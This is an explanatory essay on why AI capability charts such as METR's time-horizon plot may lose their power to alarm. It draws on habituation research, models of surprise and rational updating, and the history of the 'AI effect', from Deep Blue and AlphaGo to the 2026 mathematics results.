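# Habituation, the AI effect and the fading alarm of AI capability charts

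## Capability charts and the claim that they lose their power to alarm

A capability chart plots some measure of artificial intelligence (AI) ability against time, usually showing a steady rise. Researchers draw these charts to track and forecast progress. People who worry about AI also share them as a warning that machines will soon do things society has not prepared for. The best-known chart comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Another, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many tests into a single scale for comparing models over time.

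Capability charts may lose their power to alarm because people get used to change they expect and tend to think less of an ability once a machine has it. An informed reader can already guess the next point on a capability chart, whereas the ozone hole surprised scientists when a British team reported it in 1985. Governments signed a treaty to protect the ozone layer two years later.

### What METR's chart measures

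METR's chart plots each AI system's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure because models reach top scores on ordinary tests faster and faster, and a score on an old test is a poor guide to a score on its replacement. Human working time gives old and new tests a common unit.

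Each point on the chart is based on how long tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They timed skilled professionals on most of them and had to estimate the time for about twenty. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longest tasks, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips, takes a programmer about eight hours.

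The AI models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and software marked the results. To each model's record of successes and failures the researchers fitted a curve:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The values of h and β are the ones that best fit the model's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, which σ turns into a 50% chance of success, so h is the time horizon. β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer.

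Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon in the March 2025 paper, at 59 minutes. For an 80% success rate, its horizon shrinks to about 15 minutes. Those two values imply a β of about 1 (in natural logarithms), so the odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. On that curve, the model would finish an eight-hour task about one time in nine.

The 50% mark is a convention that some readers dislike. The blog post *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) argues for the 80% version of the chart because a 50% chance of completing a six-hour task is close to useless, since three such tasks in a row would all succeed only one time in eight. The stricter standard lowers the trend line but barely changes its slope. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212.

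METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several natural misreadings of the chart. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone; models usually finish several times faster. The tasks are also self-contained and come with clear instructions, so a model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do any two hours of office work. The fair human comparison is a new hire or a freelancer who lacks background knowledge of the project. The 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

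### Why steady doubling makes a straight line

The horizons in the 2025 paper range from seconds, for models from 2019, to about an hour. On a linear axis, the early models would all sit along the bottom and the recent ones would rise steeply at the right. A logarithmic axis avoids this by making equal multiples the same height, so the step from one minute to two minutes is as tall as the step from one hour to two hours.

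Suppose the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months. After m months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + m/d

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. Explosive growth therefore looks orderly on such a chart, and only a change in the doubling time bends the line.

Kwa and colleagues fitted a line of this kind to 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The doubling time was 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The warning comes from extending the line. METR's plain-language announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), projected that within five years AI agents would handle a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

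The line has since steepened. The forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year*, written early in 2026 from METR's data, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. That means the doubling time fell from about seven months to about 3.6. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Models were also becoming too capable for the tasks used to measure them, and in May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

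Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

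Statisticians dispute how far single points on the charts can be trusted. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026) showed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal steps up the axis are not equal steps in difficulty. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than getting from 30 minutes to five hours.

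### The claim in three parts

The claim that capability charts lose their power to alarm bundles together three statements, and each could be true without the others.

One claim is that an expected step on a chart draws less response than an unexpected one. Psychologists call it habituation when the response to a repeated stimulus weakens for reasons other than tired senses or muscles. Surprise is the gap between what a person expected and what they observed. A new model that lands on the trend line therefore doesn't surprise someone who knows the line, even if its horizon is twice the previous model's.

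In early 2026, a new result did startle an expert. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and the seven-month doubling trend predicted a little over six hours for a model released two and a half months later. METR estimated about twelve hours for that later model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that forecasts she had made in January already felt much too conservative. The confidence interval included the on-trend value, however, so the result was not clearly off the trend.

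Another version of the claim is about discounting, where each milestone counts for less once it is reached. A milestone is a named achievement, such as beating a chess champion, that people treat as a mark of progress. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as real intelligence once a machine has it. Discounting differs from habituation because it concerns what people think an achievement is worth. A feat can come as a shock and still look like mere calculation a year later. On METR's chart, round task lengths can serve as milestones. AI models have already passed an hour but have not yet reached a month of work.

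People conclude from these that a chart's alarm value, the amount by which it raises or sustains concern in those who see it, falls over time. The inference is weak for three reasons. A trend can steepen and surprise even those who had got used to it, as METR's did. People may also respond to the level of capability as well as the latest increase, since a machine that does a day's work threatens a livelihood in a way that a machine picking file names does not. And new viewers keep arriving who have had no chance to get used to the chart.

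Alarm could also fade for reasons other than habituation. A war or rising prices may crowd AI out of the news, or people may try the models and find them useful. A fall in public concern would therefore be weak evidence for habituation by itself. People could also react less to expected advances than to surprising ones even if overall concern rose.

### Attention, concern and support for action

"Alarm" also combines several different reactions. Attention is whether people notice a signal, look at it and talk about it. Salience is how strongly it holds their attention compared with other matters. Concern is how much they worry about what it means. Support for action is their willingness to back laws, spending or limits, including ones that require them to give something up.

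Attention to a warning, worry about the risk and support for action don't always go together. Someone who accepted the message of METR's chart in 2025 may skip every later update and still be just as worried. Another person may be equally worried but support no measures because they think nothing can be done. People can also support measures they rarely think about. Most people give no thought to fire codes in an ordinary week but would object if their city scrapped them. Clicks and shares measure attention, so counting them cannot settle whether a warning has failed.

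Investors can see a rising line on a capability chart as good news, so the chart can attract their attention without causing the concern that a warning is meant to produce. The essay *measuring is not enough anymore* argues that the time horizon graph has probably brought more venture funding into AI, and that the most widely read writing about it puts no more emphasis on safety than other writing on frontier AI. The essay describes its look at public coverage as superficial, so it is better evidence that attention can come without concern than of how often this happens. It also quotes an OpenAI employee who called the graph "a load bearing institution" for the world's stock markets.

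Specialists are the most likely to have got used to the chart. ErnestScribbler introduces it to readers of an AI forum by writing "You've all seen it." According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople have shared screenshots of it endlessly. But specialists also know the trend well enough to notice a departure from it, as Cotra did.

Officials tend to see the chart in briefings and reports. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policy readers, describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large synthesis of research on AI's capabilities and risks. A chart can influence policy through such a report without alarming any of the officials who use it, so their emotional response may matter less than the public's.

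The wider public gets the chart mostly second-hand. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a general news story, attributed the "excitement and unease" over it to people who already watch AI. People who have never seen the chart cannot have habituated to it, though they may have grown used to AI news in general. Fading alarm among specialists would therefore be weak evidence of fading alarm among the public, and vice versa.

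Six kinds of evidence bear on the claim, and much of it is indirect. Theories of habituation predict how people should respond to a steady trend, but they are based on research with stimuli much simpler than a graph. Historical cases, from chess computers to the ozone hole, show what happened but not what would have happened otherwise. Experiments can isolate a cause, usually over a short time and with an artificial warning. Field data on unusual weather cover real people over years as their baseline (what they treat as normal) shifts, but these data concern temperature. Reactions to actual capability charts are the most direct evidence, and they come mainly from people interested enough to write about them. Repeated surveys measure public concern about AI up to late 2026, but by themselves they can't be used to separate the effect of a chart from that of other news.

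## How habituation works and what it predicts for a steady trend

Habituation is one of the simplest forms of learning, and psychologists have studied it mostly in reflexes. A cat turns its head when a bell rings, but if the bell keeps ringing, the cat turns less often and less far. The encyclopedia article *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* explains how researchers know that the cat still hears the bell and isn't physically tired. The first relay in the brain's hearing pathway responds to the bell as strongly as before, and a different stimulus can still make the cat turn its head. After a mouse runs past, the cat may turn towards the bell again when it rings.

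Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer listed nine characteristics of habituation in 1966. A group led by Catharine Rankin revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth. In *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (2019), Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues quote the revised wording and note that researchers agree on the characteristics but not on what causes them.

### Which signals lose their effect fastest

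A habituating response often drops quickly at first and then levels off. For example, a response that starts at 100 and closes half the remaining distance to a floor of 20 with each repetition runs 100, 60, 40, 30, 25. The floor can be above zero, so people could habituate to a chart and still respond to it a little every time.

Responses to weak signals fade faster than responses to strong ones, and responses to very strong signals may not fade at all. Responses also fade faster when the signal is frequent. A line on a screen is a weak signal compared with losing a job, and people who follow AI news see a new model on a chart every few weeks. Both facts suggest that their response to these charts would fade quickly.

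Habituation that develops quickly may not last. Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, discusses a 1970 experiment by Michael Davis, who repeatedly startled rats at short or long intervals. Responses usually fall faster when the intervals are short. But when Davis gave all the rats the same test afterwards, the long-interval group responded less. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* describes a similar reversal for intensity, with strong stimuli producing more habituation than weak ones when both are followed by the same test. If charts work the same way, a yearly chart would lose its effect more slowly than a weekly one, but the loss would last longer.

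When the signal stops for a while, the response at least partly recovers, but it fades faster with each new series of repetitions. Continuing to repeat the signal after the response has reached its lowest level can delay the later recovery. A quiet half-year in AI should therefore make the next chart more striking, though less so each time the pattern repeats.

Habituation is also specific to the stimulus. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) uses this to distinguish habituation from being full. People who work for one kind of food in an experiment gradually slow down, but they speed up again when the experimenter offers a different food, which fullness cannot explain. By analogy, a reader who scrolls past the time-horizon chart might still stop at a chart of AI-run cyberattacks. But the evidence for specificity is firmer in animals than in people.

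When the mouse made the cat notice the bell again, it caused dishabituation, the return of a weakened response after a different or stronger stimulus. The effect fades if the same interruption happens repeatedly. A frightening demonstration of AI could make people respond to the chart again, but monthly demonstrations should work less and less well.

### Sokolov's comparator model

The Soviet psychologist Evgeny Sokolov built a theory of habituation around the orienting reflex, the body's response when an animal or a person notices something new. The eyes and head turn, the heart slows and the skin sweats slightly. Ivan Pavlov, who discovered the reflex, called it the "what-is-it reflex".

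Sokolov's *Orienting Reflex Habituation* describes what psychologists call a comparator model. The brain builds a model of a repeated stimulus, including its intensity, pitch, location and duration, and compares each new stimulus with it. There is no orienting response if the two match, but otherwise the response grows with the size of the difference.

The effect of a chart therefore depends on what its viewers remember. Someone who remembers only the last point will find the next one higher than expected, while someone who has learned the slope will find nothing new in a point on the line. A point well below the line should also attract notice, since any mismatch with what viewers expect does so.

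The theory covers a stimulus's importance as well as its novelty. A tone that no longer draws a response will draw one again if the experimenter announces that it is now the target. Sokolov notes that patients with frontal lobe damage don't show this recovery, although they still respond to new sounds. Explaining why the next point on a chart matters might similarly regain the attention of people who have stopped looking.

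Steiner and Barry (2014), in *The mechanism of dishabituation*, tested several of these ideas on 24 students by measuring tiny changes in sweating. The students heard the same short tone ten times, about 14 seconds apart, then one tone of a different pitch, then the original again. In one round they had no task, and in the other they silently counted the tones. Their responses shrank over the first ten tones, rose at the odd one, and were still larger when the original tone returned than just before the odd one. Counting made the responses larger overall but did not stop them from shrinking.

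The experiment also tested a rival explanation, the dual-process theory of Philip Groves and Richard Thompson, in which a new stimulus causes dishabituation by raising general arousal. Steiner and Barry found no significant correlation between how much a student's arousal rose and how much the response to the original tone recovered (0.21 without a task and 0.17 with counting). They concluded that the odd tone had disrupted habituation itself, as Sokolov proposed. But with only 24 students, a correlation had to exceed about 0.34 to be significant on their test, so they could have missed a modest one.

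Allan Wagner's theory gives more weight to the setting. It treats the mental representation of a stimulus as many small elements, each of which is inactive, active or temporarily unable to become active again. In a simulation by Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues, the first presentation activates 80% of the elements at its peak. A second one soon afterwards activates only about half as many, because many elements have not yet recovered. Over longer periods, the place where the stimulus usually occurs comes to prime the brain for it, so the response should partly return in a new place. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviewed evidence that habituation can be tied to its context. A person who ignores the chart on social media might therefore notice it in a newspaper, even if Wagner's account of the mechanism is wrong.

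### When the signal keeps rising

The points on a capability chart keep rising, unlike a bell that is equally loud every time. Ponce, Quintana and colleagues (2011) tested a rising signal in *Habituation of the eyeblink response in humans*. They played 110 short tones to two groups of people and measured how strongly the tones made them blink. One group heard every tone at 90 decibels, while the other heard tones that rose from 60 to 90 decibels in 3-decibel steps.

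The decibel scale is logarithmic, and three more decibels means about twice the sound power. The rising tones therefore doubled in power ten times, much like a trend that forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The people who heard the rising tones habituated more than the people who heard 90 decibels throughout, and the loud tone had less effect on them.

This is the closest reflex research comes to supporting the claim about steady charts, but it has limits. Davis and Wagner had found the same pattern in startled rats, but Ponce and colleagues point out that studies of involuntary bodily responses in people have not shown it clearly. Both groups also ended at a volume that was unpleasant at worst, while AI ability has no such agreed ceiling.

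Gershman gives a reason why a strong enough signal should have the opposite effect. He treats habituation as a way of working out whether something is dangerous. The sensitive plant *Mimosa* folds its leaves when something touches them, which protects the plant but interrupts photosynthesis. In steady rain, it opens them again. In Gershman's model, the strength of a response equals the probability that the underlying threat is above a danger threshold:

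response = Φ((x̂ − ψ)/σ)

Here x̂ is the organism's best estimate of how strong the threat is, σ is its uncertainty, ψ is the threshold, and Φ is the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Repetition makes the organism more certain, so σ shrinks. With a threshold of 0.5, the value Gershman used, and an estimate of 0.2, the response drops from 38% to 16% as σ falls from 1 to 0.3. If the estimate is 0.8, the same fall in σ raises the response from 62% to 84%. Psychologists use the term "sensitization" for a response that increases with repetition.

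Applied to a chart, the model predicts that repetition will calm people who think the ability shown is harmless and alarm people who already think it is dangerous. A line that keeps rising should also eventually cross any fixed threshold. Gershman did not simulate an audience that learns a rising trend, but he notes that the model could handle environments that change this way.

### Three audiences for the same trend

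What a steady trend does to surprise depends on the baseline that people compare it with. Let ability follow the same doubling formula as METR's time horizon, with t for the time and d for the doubling time, both in months:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/d)

Surprise can be expressed as the ratio of what people observe to what they treat as normal, so a ratio of 1 means no surprise.

An audience with a fixed baseline keeps comparing new systems with those at the start. Its ratio is 2^(t/d), which grows without limit. An audience with a moving baseline treats the level of 12 months ago as normal. Its ratio is C(t)/C(t − 12), which equals 2^(12/d) and never changes. An audience that has learned the slope multiplies last year's level by the growth it expects, arrives at today's level and sees no gap. For a doubling time of seven months, the three compare as follows:

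| Audience | Ratio after 1 year | Ratio after 2 years | Ratio after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 3.3 | 10.8 | 35.3 |
| Baseline of 12 months ago | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Has learned the slope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only viewers who have learned the slope stop being surprised altogether. Viewers whose baseline moves with the trend are surprised by the same amount each year. Repetition could still wear that surprise down, but the moving baseline alone does not. The claim that a steady chart loses its power to alarm therefore depends on viewers either learning the slope or habituating to a constant yearly jump.

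Acceleration changes the picture. The fall in METR's doubling time to about 3.6 months raises the 12-month ratio from 3.3 to about 10. Someone who expected the old pace and met the new one would see about three times the forecast:

2^(12/3.6 − 12/7) ≈ 3.1

The faster pace surprises people who had learned the earlier slope, but the surprise may not last. If they come to expect the new pace, the next year won't surprise them, even though ability grows tenfold. The doubling time would have to fall to about 2.4 months to surprise them as much again. People who compare ability with last year's level would keep seeing a tenfold gap for as long as the faster pace continued.

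By the same arithmetic, a slowdown looks like a disappointment. If ability went back to doubling every seven months, people who expected ten times last year's level would see about a third of what they expected. They might conclude that AI had stalled, although ability had more than tripled in a year.

These numbers illustrate the logic and are not fitted to anyone's reactions. The 12-month lag is arbitrary. Researchers have measured the baseline for unusual weather, and it shifts over years. People also hold more than one baseline at once. A programmer may compare a new model with last month's model when choosing a tool and with their own skills when worrying about work.

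The prediction also depends on measuring change in ratios. Gershman assumes that organisms perceive intensity on a logarithmic scale, which fits much research on the senses, but people may think about working time in plain hours. With a doubling time of seven months, a time horizon that starts at one hour gains 2.3 hours in the first year, 7.5 in the second and about 25 in the third. For someone who counts hours, the jump grows each year even with a moving baseline.

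A danger threshold can also make viewers more concerned without their being surprised. Suppose a viewer would start to worry seriously once AI could do a month of skilled work, or about 160 hours. Starting from a horizon of one hour, reaching that threshold would take a little over seven doublings, or 51 months at the seven-month pace and 26 months at the faster one. The viewer could predict the date exactly and still be alarmed when it came, unless the threshold had moved up by then.

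### Other reasons why alarm could fade

A weaker reaction to a chart can also be perfectly reasonable. An expected point carries little news, so a person who updates beliefs rationally should hardly react to it. Their concern, however, should stay roughly where it was. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI disaster at 20% and thinks there is a 90% chance that the next model will land on the trend. If an off-trend jump would raise their estimate to 29%, then an on-trend result should lower it only to 19%, because today's estimate has to equal the average of the possible later ones:

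0.9 × 19% + 0.1 × 29% = 20%

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this principle to AI risk in a 2023 essay, arguing that people should never think it more than 50% likely that their estimate of a risk will later double. Someone who puts the risk at 1% but fully expects to put it at 2% after seeing a few more models should already have a higher estimate. On this view, people should become alarmed by a predictable chart when they learn to predict it.

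Habituation and rational updating overlap. In Gershman's model, a response fades because the organism correctly infers that a repeated signal is harmless. A fall in concern about AI would be an error if it came from repetition alone, among people who had learned nothing reassuring about AI.

The cry-wolf effect is a weaker response to a warning caused by earlier false alarms. It differs from habituation because it depends on what happened after each warning, whereas habituation can result from exposure alone. The two may be related, though. Dissegna and colleagues discuss an account by Geoffrey Hall and Gabriel Rodríguez in which a repeated stimulus loses salience because nothing follows it.

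People can also learn too much from a few false alarms, for example by dismissing a small but serious risk after three quiet years. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* illustrates this with Western weapons for Ukraine. Each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike under one theory and no chance under another. If the two theories start out equally likely, three deliveries without a strike should lower belief in the dangerous one only from 50% to 48.5%. Halving its odds would take about 34 uneventful deliveries.

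The cry-wolf effect is hard to apply to capability charts because their forecasts of ability can come true without any disaster. Viewers who read a chart as a forecast of disaster may count every quiet month as a false alarm, while those who read it as a forecast of ability will see its warning repeatedly confirmed.

Public interest may also follow a cycle that has little to do with any one signal. In 1972, the political scientist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle with five stages. At first, only experts and campaigners know about a problem. A crisis then alarms the public and makes people enthusiastic about solving the problem. Next, they realize what they would have to give up to solve it, and their interest gradually declines. Finally, the issue enters what Downs, as quoted by Matthew Cahn, called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

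Critics object that Downs ignored how one issue can raise or suppress attention to another, and how new institutions can sustain attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for traces of the cycle in US government organizations. Organizational activity peaked at the same time as public concern or immediately afterwards. A brief period of alarm may therefore be enough for officials to set up an agency or pass a law, if they act before it fades.

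Finally, other worries can crowd out AI. This kind of competition is easy to confuse with habituation, because alarm could return after a pause in either case. Different observations would support each explanation:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Habituation | Frequent viewers of a chart react less than occasional viewers who know the trend equally well |
| Rational updating | Attention to on-trend points falls, but estimates of the risk stay about level |
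| Cry-wolf effect | Trust in those who issue warnings falls after a failed prediction and recovers after a correct one |
| Issue-attention cycle | Concern falls once debate turns to the cost of action, even among people who have never seen a chart |
| Competition from other worries | Concern about AI falls as another worry grows, and unrelated issues lose attention at the same time |

Researchers would learn little from comparing frequent and occasional viewers unless they randomly assigned some people to see the chart more often. People who choose to look at it every month differ from others in many ways, including how much they knew and worried to begin with. Several explanations could also be true at once.

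### From reflexes to public opinion

Gershman cites examples of habituation in single-celled animals, plants and even isolated cells. Since it is so widespread, it would be odd if people didn't also habituate to the news they read. But organisms without a nervous system cannot share a mechanism with rats or people, so similar habituation curves can have very different causes.

Some parts of the theory carry over better than others. Sokolov found that the orienting reflex habituates to the meaning of stimuli as well as to their physical features, so people could plausibly get used to a message even when its words and pictures change. The importance of the stimulus probably matters here too. Lloyd and colleagues place stimuli on a scale from neutral ones, such as a light coming on, to biologically important ones, such as food and pain, and argue that responses to neutral ones habituate faster.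 For most people a chart is close to the neutral end, so their response to it should fade faster than their response to a dismissal letter that mentions AI.

Extending the theory from reflexes to opinion changes the response most. Blinking and sweating are brief reactions, and the reflex experiments include nothing like a belief that lasts after the reaction ends. Applied strictly, the theory predicts that people will become less attentive to the chart. The experiments do not test whether people will also become less concerned or less supportive of regulation.

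Repetition can even strengthen the response to an unpleasant signal. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues note that when something unpleasant keeps happening in a setting, the setting itself can come to provoke an emotional response, which then strengthens the reaction to the next occurrence. A person who has read many worrying stories about AI might feel uneasy on opening the next one. Habituation and this kind of conditioning can operate at the same time and partly hide each other, so both may be happening even when the response stays flat.

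The average response to a chart can stay high while each person's response falls, because new viewers keep arriving. Journalists look for novelty on behalf of their readers, so editors who tire of a steady trend may stop covering it. The public would then hear less about the trend without having habituated to it.

The time scales also differ greatly. Steiner and Barry's students heard a tone about every 14 seconds, and the tenth characteristic on Rankin's list concerns effects that last hours, days or weeks. A capability chart gains points over months and years, which leaves plenty of time between them for spontaneous recovery. Brain-imaging studies of people who repeatedly see the same computer warning are closer to the case of a chart than studies using tones, but they cannot directly show how several years of rising lines affect public concern.

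## The AI effect: how milestones are discounted once reached

A single event can set off the AI effect, but only in people who change their minds about whether a task takes intelligence. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) describes the effect as starting from the assumption that it does. Someone who always thought of chess as calculation and is unimpressed by a chess computer is therefore not showing the AI effect, because they have not changed their mind.

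### Where the idea comes from

Alan Turing came close to describing the AI effect in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*. In its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he argued that whether people regard something as intelligent depends partly on "our own state of mind and training". Two people could disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them had worked out its rules. This suggests a cause of the AI effect, although Turing was not describing standards that change after a machine succeeds.

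Gonçalves argues that Turing expected experts to explain machine intelligence away, and that this is one reason why the Turing test of 1950 uses ordinary people as judges. But Turing predicted that general opinion would come to accept the idea, and that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, made two separate remarks about this in *Machines Who Think* (1979, expanded in 2004). The first is that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. The second, her "odd paradox", is about credit. Other fields took over the AI programs that worked, and AI researchers kept only the problems they had not yet solved. Later writers often confuse the two, quoting the "odd paradox" as a remark about critics denying intelligence.

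The best-known saying about the AI effect, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", is a misquotation. Douglas Hofstadter credited it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and called it Tesler's Theorem. In an online *CV*, Tesler gives the wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" and dates the remark to about 1970. He was making a claim about how people define intelligence, which he applied to animals as well as machines, while Hofstadter's version is a joke about a research field. Hofstadter comes closer to Tesler's meaning when he explains the theorem, writing that once somebody has programmed a mental function, people stop seeing it as essential to real thinking.

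The roboticist Rodney Brooks told *Wired* in 2002 that each piece of intelligence "stops being magical" when researchers figure it out, and that people then call it just a computation. Turing made the same point about explanation. People usually credit John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", with a similar remark that no one calls it AI once it works. The remark became well known through the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer's 2011 obituary of McCarthy.

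### Four milestones before and after

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess, and that such a program might get bored and ask to talk about poetry instead. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't.

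Deep Blue won a full match in May 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. IBM wrote on its website that the short answer to whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence was "no". The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that saying Deep Blue doesn't think about chess is like saying an airplane doesn't fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison to argue the opposite, that a machine could get around the need for deep thought just as an airplane gets around the need to flap.

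Hofstadter's change of mind fits the AI effect closely, but some people had never regarded chess as evidence of intelligence. Gonçalves recounts that Turing was happy to use chess as a first test of machine intelligence until critics dismissed it in 1949 as merely following rules. Their objection, almost half a century before Deep Blue's victory, helped push Turing towards conversation as a harder test.

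Two months after Kasparov's defeat, the *New York Times* presented the board game Go as the next test and suggested that a computer beating a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. The astrophysicist Piet Hut thought this might take a hundred years. Less than nineteen years later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. A common response was that AlphaGo could only play Go. Lee, by contrast, said in a documentary about the match that he had taken the program for a machine that calculated probabilities until one of its moves convinced him that it was creative.

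In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed a conversation test to replace the question "Can machines think?" Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of it in 2025. Judges exchanged messages with a person and a machine for five minutes and then decided which was which. They mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. They mistook ELIZA, a simple scripted program from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time.

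Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* remarks that this result "barely made the news". The lack of coverage is weak evidence for the AI effect, because the Turing test had lost much of its standing long before. Gonçalves writes that Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, had turned the test into a question about how easily people are fooled, and annual contests starting in the 1990s rewarded chatbots built to fool them. By 1995, the researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford were calling the test harmful to AI research. By 2025, many people had also been talking to ChatGPT for over two years, so a pass could hardly have surprised them.

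The mathematics results of 2026 produced the quickest response. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, on a Tuesday in September. That Friday, 25 Fields Medal winners published a statement, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

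This differs from the reaction to chess because the medallists did not deny that the machines were capable. They agreed that solving a famous problem had always been "a certain sign of new insights", but complained that AI companies had broken that connection by producing solutions faster than anyone could digest them.

They were applying an existing standard. Thurston, also a Fields medallist, argued in the 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics. The essay's example was the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough for any map. Two mathematicians had proved it with a huge computer calculation, and Thurston thought their colleagues were uneasy because they wanted to understand the proof, not because they doubted it. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) adds that Thurston was defending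 his own work, which critics had used as an example of speculative mathematics. In June, three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) named human understanding as the primary goal.

Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, points out that mathematicians had picked the Millennium Prize problems themselves, with a million dollars for each solution, and then worried about how a solution came about. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agreed that understanding is the point. But he wrote that universities and journals had counted papers for decades, and that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing them.

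Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, disputed the standard itself. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to gain understanding, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding in order to solve problems. Gowers had described this range of attitudes a quarter of a century earlier, so the medallists' principle was old, but mathematicians had never all shared it.

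The other reply in Proofs and Prompts came from Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who supports AI mathematics but also discounted the milestone. He suggested that if machines with enough computing power can solve the celebrated problems, then the problems did not need exceptional human ingenuity after all.

### Why achievements lose their standing

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, describes a cycle in which somebody proposes a test that no mechanical method seems able to pass, and somebody else writes a program that passes it. Because people understand the program, they conclude that the test never required intelligence. This account fits Deep Blue well but should fit today's language models badly, since even their makers cannot fully explain how they arrive at an answer. People discount them anyway by saying that they only predict the next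 word. That describes what the models trained to do without explaining how they do it, but it may feel enough like an explanation to remove the mystery.

Tesler attributed the effect to pride. He argued that many people define humanity partly by its intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence. It is hard to tell from the historical record whether people were protecting their pride or honestly reconsidering what intelligence is, though Santoro and Monin have looked for the first motive in experiments on what people consider essential to being human.

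McCorduck's paradox can arise without anyone having a motive to discount AI. Bolter (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence*, observed that commercial robots had already become too practical to interest many AI specialists. In his online notebook *Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi lists chess, planning and scheduling among the topics that became ordinary computing, and notes that nobody regards a phone as a mind because it plans routes. When AI techniques become ordinary computing, the public is less likely to notice progress in AI. This effect has probably weakened since chatbots became popular, because companies now have a strong reason to label their products "AI".

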